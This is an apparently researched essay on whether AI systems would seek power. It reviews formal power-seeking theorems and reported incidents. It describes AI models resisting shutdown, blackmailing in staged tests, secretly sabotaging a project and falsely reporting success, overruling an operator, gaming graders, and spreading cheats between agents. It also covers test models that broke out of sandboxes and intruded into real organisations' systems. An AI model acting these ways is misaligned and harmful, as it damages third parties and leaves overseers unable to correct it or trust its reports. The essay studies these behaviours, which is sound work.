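The theorem doesn't require goals to be chosen at random, and nobody expects those of real AI systems to be. Any four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms, one to each, in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that everything an agent can do from one state matches, after some relabelling, part of what it can do from another. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the second state more power than the first as give it less. They prove a similar result about which actions are optimal, under some further conditions. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, then for any given state, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid ending up there for ever.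 One such state is shutdown. In Pac-Man, the game ends on a single final screen if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the result is not true by definition. In a small maze, going north keeps three lasting states within reach, while going north-east gives up one of them and leads more directly to the other two. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of random goals. For the other two-thirds, the agent does better by going straight to the state it prefers, because it already knows what it wants and would have to take a detour to keep more options open.

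Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world and follows an optimal policy, and they note that neither is usually true of real tasks. They conjecture but don't prove that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

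Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem in the argument for a takeover. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that Turner and colleagues set out to show that agents would seek power over people, but mostly show that agents would avoid shutdown. In the takeover argument, resistance to shutdown usually comes in later, to explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, and it doesn't explain why the system would try. Power in the theorem also just means a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted only to save whales would seek it too.

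Avoiding shutdown could still lead to conflict if people control the switch, but the robot at the junction faces no people and can stay on just by walking the other way. A real system might stay on most easily by being useful, or by copying itself where no one would notice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

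Thorstad's objection about threat durability is that developers might easily be able to remove the danger. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the robot's alternative is still the corridor with three rooms, the same calculation as before implies that 97 per cent of random goals would send a patient robot to Dreamland. If we trust the calculation, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

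A defender of the theorem would presumably answer that a sensible agent would see 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this answer abandons the argument from the number of states. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't predict whether an agent will go there, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't predict whether an agent will avoid it. To know which differences between states matter, we need to know something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

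I think the most serious objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a rearrangement that swaps some pairs of rewards and leaves the rest alone. If shutdown is worth 1 to a robot and every room is worth 0, it will shut down every time, even though three of the four ways of placing that single reward would make it go down the corridor. The number of arrangements that favor the corridor matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them.

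Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing, where helping her is worth 1 to him and robbing her is worth −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but his upbringing and his capacity to learn right from wrong made that very unlikely. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of these values favour a crime, yet he is hardly any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

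### When goals really are random

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational.

In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose the robot at the junction could choose between shutdown and a machine that put it in one of the three rooms at random. For any set of desires that favoured the machine, there would be an equally likely set that favoured shutdown, so the robot would have a 50 per cent chance of preferring each. The figure in the original example is 75 per cent only because the robot can choose its room later.

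Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to take over the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. With desires this varied, every option has some chance of being chosen. Each has at least a 25 per cent chance if Sia has three options, and at least a 12.5 per cent chance if she has four.

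He does find three tendencies that random desires don't cancel out:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, under an additional assumption about how her desires are distributed.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to choose actions that may give her more choices later on.

Sia's tendency to keep her desires supports one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that makes her take the first prize. She may care which desires she has when she gets the first prize, so there are three possible results: the first prize with her old desires, the second prize with her old desires, or the first prize with her new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.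 But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The tendency towards more choices agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow shows that it is not the same as a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She takes the safe option immediately in only one plan, but plays at least one round in many others. If her desires are random, and she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

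It is also unclear whether eliminating people would give Sia more choices. People might threaten to shut her down, and a shutdown would end her choices. But dealing with other thinking beings requires many decisions, so a world without them might offer fewer. Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another without being likely. If someone asks him to name a number up to a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he will probably say neither. He concludes that the three tendencies he describes give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

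### Tarsney's partial defence

Gallow's and Thorstad's objections don't rule out a better formal argument. Tarsney (2025) tries to supply one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents would seek power by default, but he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe.

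Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree. The agent starts at the trunk and moves along the branches until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others. Each plan gives the agent a set of odds over the final outcomes, which he calls a lottery. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries at the first.

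Tarsney then considers a "random agent", which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated goal. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that any goal is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that the agent collects rewards step by step.

With these assumptions, Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one branch over another if it offers every lottery available on the other branch and some additional ones. The agent might still be indifferent, because the additional lotteries may be no use to it. If the branch extends what the agent can do in every direction, as a large amount of money might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Tarsney thinks these results support several items on Bostrom's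 list. For example, an agent that stays alive can still choose to affect nothing, as it would if it were dead, and it usually has other options as well. Free information also leaves the agent's existing options open, because the agent can always ignore it.

However, in real choices, an option usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In his proof, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table compares these two options for ten outcomes and two kinds of agent.

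| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting odds | Nine outcomes at 11.1% each | One outcome at 25%, nine at 8.3% each |
| Expected value if nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Expected value if one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals, because its goals affect which option gives it more useful power. An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it.

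This difficulty mostly disappears if the agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An easy-to-please agent could then avoid the outcome it dislikes, and a hard-to-please agent could get the outcome it likes. For any agent that maximises expected value, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and seeking power usually brings great risks.

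Tarsney also points out that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. For example, if everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. People and AI systems would compete for power only if they wanted different things and wouldn't defer to each other. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems would be close to random.

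### How capability affects motive

If Tarsney is right, an agent's capability affects whether it has a reason to seize power, as well as its chance of succeeding. This is partly because an agent gains nothing from power it can't use. Turner and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with the example of a lottery, which a reader doesn't have the power to win merely because some ticket will win.

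In their example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two lasting states, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, and every other action leads to the third. An agent that can't find those exact actions effectively has one option on the right. If the rewards are random and the agent is patient, it will go left for two-thirds of its possible goals. An agent that knows every action can reach any of the five lasting states, and will go right for three-fifths of its possible goals. The two agents could have the same goal and make opposite choices.

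The number of outcomes that control would make possible also matters. Suppose an AI system could reach any of three lasting states by cooperating with people, and any of k others by taking control. If the rewards are random and taking control has no downside and is certain to succeed, the system would take control for a share k/(k + 3) of its possible goals. That share is 50 per cent when k is 3, 90 per cent when k is 27, and 99 per cent when k is 297. A more capable system could use more of what control offers, so its k would be larger.

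Taking control would require effort and could fail, so the other quantities in Carlsmith's framework would still matter. But a more capable system tends to have both a better chance of success and more to gain from it. A system that accepts correction while it is weak, because seeking power isn't yet worth the trouble, might therefore resist correction after becoming stronger, even if its goals haven't changed and it never planned to deceive anyone.

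The same reasoning gives some support to the view that institutions would keep AI systems under control. If owners, governments and rival AI systems can keep near-absolute power out of reach, a system has less reason to seek it, as well as less chance of getting it.

### The goals that training produces

In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from his theorems that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with ours. He has since become much more doubtful about applying the original theorem to trained systems.

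Turner's main reservation is that he and his colleagues treated the reward function as the agent's goal. He now compares a reward in training to a setting that controls how much the network learns from each example. Rewarding a model for helpful answers strengthens the habits that produced them, but it doesn't necessarily make reward the model's goal. Turner now considers it a serious mistake to confuse the two, and says this mistake led him to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking.

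Turner has also accepted an objection to studying optimal policies that he at first rejected. Another researcher had argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and would need infinite computing power, so studying it reveals little about a system that has learned a skill. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that has preferences over outcomes and plans to achieve them, whatever its training rewarded.

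*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem beyond perfect planners to agents that make mistakes or learn by exploring. This version depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its behaviour. For example, an agent might think of a few plans at random and choose the one it likes best. If most plans require it to stay on, most goals will still lead it to avoid shutdown. This answers part of the objection about optimal policies, but not Thorstad's objection that most possible goals may be nothing like the ones training produces.

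Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), try to answer that one as well. They assume that training leaves the system with some goal that fits the rewards it received, then consider a new situation in which it could be shut down. If the robot trained only in other buildings, its training rewards wouldn't determine how much it valued shutdown or the three rooms, and the earlier calculation would apply again. The weak point is the assumption that training leaves those values undetermined. A robot that had learned in other buildings to stop when asked might well do so here, and whether AI systems generalise in this way depends on how neural networks behave, which can't be worked out by counting.

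Thorstad accepts that goals sometimes go wrong in training, but he thinks the examples he examines are far too mild to support the takeover argument. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, so when it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To want to disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss.

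He also doubts that language models would make such crude mistakes. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a scenario that Russell had proposed, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked what it would do, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, and that developers no longer have to write down every exception by hand. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task if the harmful step were less obvious and would help it succeed.

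A far-sighted agent with a random goal and a free choice usually does better by keeping its options open, and would do better still with near-absolute power if it could get it without giving up much. But developers don't choose goals at random. Training might make the dangerous goals very rare, or it might favour them by rewarding whatever gets a task finished. Researchers can't work out mathematically which of these is true of present methods. They have to give trained systems a chance to gain power, or to avoid being stopped, and observe what the systems do.

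## What AI systems have done so far

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models a chance to avoid being shut down. It set OpenAI's o3 some simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown, although Palisade had instructed it to allow one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that this instruction conflicted with the instruction to complete the problems. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own, and some models still resisted in some versions of the test.

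Omohundro's chess robot would behave this way, but so would a model that had misjudged which of two orders mattered more. If adding one sentence to the instructions ends the resistance, misjudgment is the more likely explanation. The cases where resistance continued despite clearer instructions are better evidence of a tendency to put the task first, though they don't show that a model wanted to survive for any reason other than to finish the task.

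### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, also from 2025, let models read the emails of a fictional company. In one run, Claude Opus 4 found signs that the company would shut it down and evidence of an executive's affair, which it threatened to reveal. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96 per cent of the tested scenarios, and that other developers' models also behaved this way. According to passages of the study reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

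Critics found the set-up artificial because the emails contained little except a threat to the model and the means to prevent it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and used too few control conditions.

Anthropic's later work partly supports the critics. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters tend to do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which gave it little guidance for situations where it had tools and faced a dilemma of its own.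 On this account, the blackmail came from imitating fiction rather than from a settled wish to survive. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model imitating a fictional villain can still send blackmail emails if it is connected to a real account.

### Staged tests of newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The team plans to change another model, and the agent thinks the change would stop that model from saying it withdraws its consent. The agent has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it.

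Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it reasoned that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly", secretly made the disputed step ineffective and reported a success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions. One other model hid an intervention once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. These eleven models more often disobeyed openly, each blocking or altering the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs but telling the team.

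These figures can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs might still do so up to 16 per cent of the time. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion doesn't clearly explain the sabotage.

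Gemini's motive differed from the one in the shutdown tests. It worked against its assigned task because of a moral objection, and did so secretly because it expected open resistance to fail. However, the objection came from the scenario, in which Gemini was told that it had already objected.

Another scenario shows that obedience can also be a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder, who was closing his business and had paid himself $35,000. It obeyed him by sending investors a misleading figure and removing the payment from a file, but refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another run, it found stronger evidence of fraud, passed the facts to the company's lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but an agent that overrules a dishonest operator might also overrule an honest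 one by mistake.

### Training that reduced the misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tested ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

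Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI had no tools and nothing at stake in these conversations. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

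These results are hard to explain if blackmail follows from competence alone, because the training changed how the models understood their role but left them as capable as before. But a good score on a test that resembles a model's training is weak evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the models that followed it.

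### Siding with the grader

Most of a model's later training consists of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores its attempts. Researchers distinguish two faults this can produce. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would score well and acting on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it because it believes a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it would behave well only as long as it expected cheating to be noticed.

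Reward-seeking is hard to detect while the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect it, developed by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies do what they were taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

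In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one if it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest if it predicted otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on coding tasks with trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As a check, they tested conflicts between users and the company's leaders, and between each of these and an invented European law. The model's preferences among the three changed comparatively little during training, so it had become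 more responsive to graders in particular.

This is good evidence that training can make a model care about its score at its developers' expense. It is weaker evidence about why the model cares, because a model might value a high score for its own sake or seek one to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

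### How unrewarded habits spread in training

Developers don't reward models for thinking about graders, so the habit must spread in some other way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

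The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get higher rewards. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 30 per cent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. The average reward is 0.46 and the covariance is 0.18 − 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.042, so the trait's share rises by 0.042 ÷ 0.46, or about 9 points. It reaches 39 per cent after one round of training and 49 per cent after two, even though the grader checks only whether the task succeeded. In the paper's simulation, which has 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait that has no direct effect on the reward also becomes more common if it goes along with success, and rarer if it goes along with failure.

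In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a more general framework for measuring these pressures. The framework predicts that if developers spend the same computing power on more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work on all of them. For example, working out what the grader will reward helps with both coding tests and chemistry problems, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless in chemistry. *Physics of RL* had reached the same conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. The prediction matters because developers need varied training to make agents generally useful.

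In October 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally thinks about how training could change its behavior, in routine tests that did not mention training. For example, it reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes that into account when choosing what to do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit grew out of reasoning about graders.

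This is the closest any of these studies comes to Bostrom's prediction that an agent will protect its goals from change. In the cases Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Their examples show that a current model can reason this way, but not how often it does or how much the reasoning changes its actions.

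### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these studies examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on commercial and open models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could report the fault, submit correct code and fail the test, or break its instructions by cheating.

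Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

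Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheats spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent if they posted warnings.

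The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the cheating did not always continue beyond the task in which it began. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

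An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that the team permits cheating and gives them a working example to follow. They can follow it without wanting power or planning anything together. The results are still relevant to the argument that copies of one model would cooperate easily, because identical copies abandoned a rule together after one of them broke it. A developer that tests agents only one at a time would miss this behavior.

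### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual restrictions to see what they could do, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Veiga reports that one of the models was more capable than any OpenAI had released, and that the company called the intrusion a "significant security incident". In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case.

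OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, the model's task was to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

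| Model | Harm to others | What the model did about signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
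| An unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application | Carried on for most of the run, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Tried to abandon the task first, and could not |

Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic found the first three cases on 24 July, the day after it began to look, and the earliest of them dated from April. The fourth dated from January and went undiscovered for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring it adds to its public products, because it wanted to measure what they could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

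Anthropic changed its account of the models' motives. In July it mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models had kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had resumed the Mythos 5 run from different points after changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

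Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also thinks the research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, which in this case was true.

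After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that runs during tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

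One incident outside any test resembles the blackmail experiments, because an autonomous agent tried to pressure a person who was blocking its task. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected a change the agent had proposed. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, but he did not.

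### The International AI Safety Report and later events

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published that February with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control. One of the Anthropic intrusions had already happened by then, but no one discovered it for another six months.

The later events don't overturn that judgement. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious runs, and no model resisted. Its models had mostly relied on basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, but OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which suggests that capabilities were growing. The Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in if anyone had been watching. For several months, the developers could have stopped these systems but didn't know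 they needed to.

### Is overstepping an early form of power-seeking?

Some researchers think a system that oversteps its limits to finish a task is already seeking power in a small way. Mythos 5, for example, had to find one piece of hidden text, and along the way it looked for money, set up an account it could publish from, and used someone else's passwords. Bostrom's list would lead one to expect all three.

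Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which a model learned to cheat on real coding exercises. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They add that a model determined to get high scores might eventually try to seize control of the scoring. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains how such motives could lead to human disempowerment, and describes its analysis as speculative.

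Others regard overstepping as a different fault from seeking control, closer to the carelessness of a courier who endangers people by running red lights to deliver on time. Anthropic found no sign in the four intrusions that its models pursued anything beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. None tried to copy itself elsewhere. This matters because, in Carlsmith's framework, a system has a reason to take control only if it cares about outcomes for long enough to benefit. A model that only wants to finish the current exercise, or to get a good score for it, has no use for power after the exercise ends.

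The second view fits the evidence about present systems' goals better. Nearly all the misconduct served a task that a person had set, and much of it declined when developers improved the training or made the instructions clearer. Gemini's secret sabotage and GLM-5.3's reasoning about its future training fit less well, because both involve an aim beyond the immediate task. However, the sabotage came from a scenario built to provoke it, and GLM-5.3's reasoning seemed to serve the developers' goals.

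The second view is less reassuring about whether the fault will stay limited. Researchers could look for agents that keep passwords or money they no longer need for a task, or that gather more than the task ever required. But a system might become dangerous without doing either. A day-long hacking exercise requires only a few stolen passwords, whereas an agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years would have a use for money, allies and freedom from interruption the whole time. The recklessness that Mythos 5 showed could then look much like a pursuit of power.

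## Does greater ability win power?

An AI agent that wanted money, allies or freedom from interruption would have to get them from the people who have them. Carlsmith and Soares disagree widely about how likely it is that such an attempt would disempower nearly everyone. Nobody can test this directly without risking that outcome, so most of the evidence comes from cases where one group was more capable than another.

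### Gorillas and people

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes what he calls the gorilla problem. People and gorillas share an ancestor that lived roughly ten million years ago. Gorillas are much stronger, but people have brains about three times as large, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what people do to their forests. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future if they built machines that surpassed them in intelligence.

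A common reply is that people had large brains for a very long time before they had much power. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Even if human dominance began earlier, about 45,000 years ago, when people probably helped wipe out Australia's largest animals, it came after some 250,000 years in which people lived in small bands and had little effect on other species. On this view, people became powerful because language let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned.

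The deaths of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills show how little people can achieve through intelligence without that inheritance. In 1861 they starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. The explorers ate the same fern, but probably didn't know how to make it safe. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues found similar evidence in children. Two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space and quantity, but were far better at learning from others.

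This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a bigger brain leads directly to power. It is less reassuring about AI, because even if accumulated knowledge made people powerful, a language model starts with much of what people have written down, and its copies can share whatever they learn. AI systems still lack the parts of culture that people don't write down, such as practical skills, and they lack the trust that comes from belonging to a community.

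A more serious weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that gorillas didn't design people and have never been able to read our plans, retrain us or cut off our food. People can do the equivalent to AI systems, at least for now. The gorillas' history shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more able one that bears it no ill will. But it is only one case, and we can't infer from it how likely the same outcome is when the less able side starts with all the power.

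### Swedish chief executives

The differences in ability between people are much smaller, but the data are much better. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly every 18-year-old man. These covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored his "noncognitive ability", which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The study followed 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

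The median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent. Noncognitive ability better predicted who would become a chief executive. When Adams and colleagues combined both scores with height, weighting each by how well it predicted appointments, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on the combined measure.

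Ability helped these men. If half of the chief executives came from the top 17 per cent, a man in that group was about five times as likely to get such a job as a man outside it. But for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive and never held such a post in those seven years. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay these executives received. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the cleverest people don't want the job.

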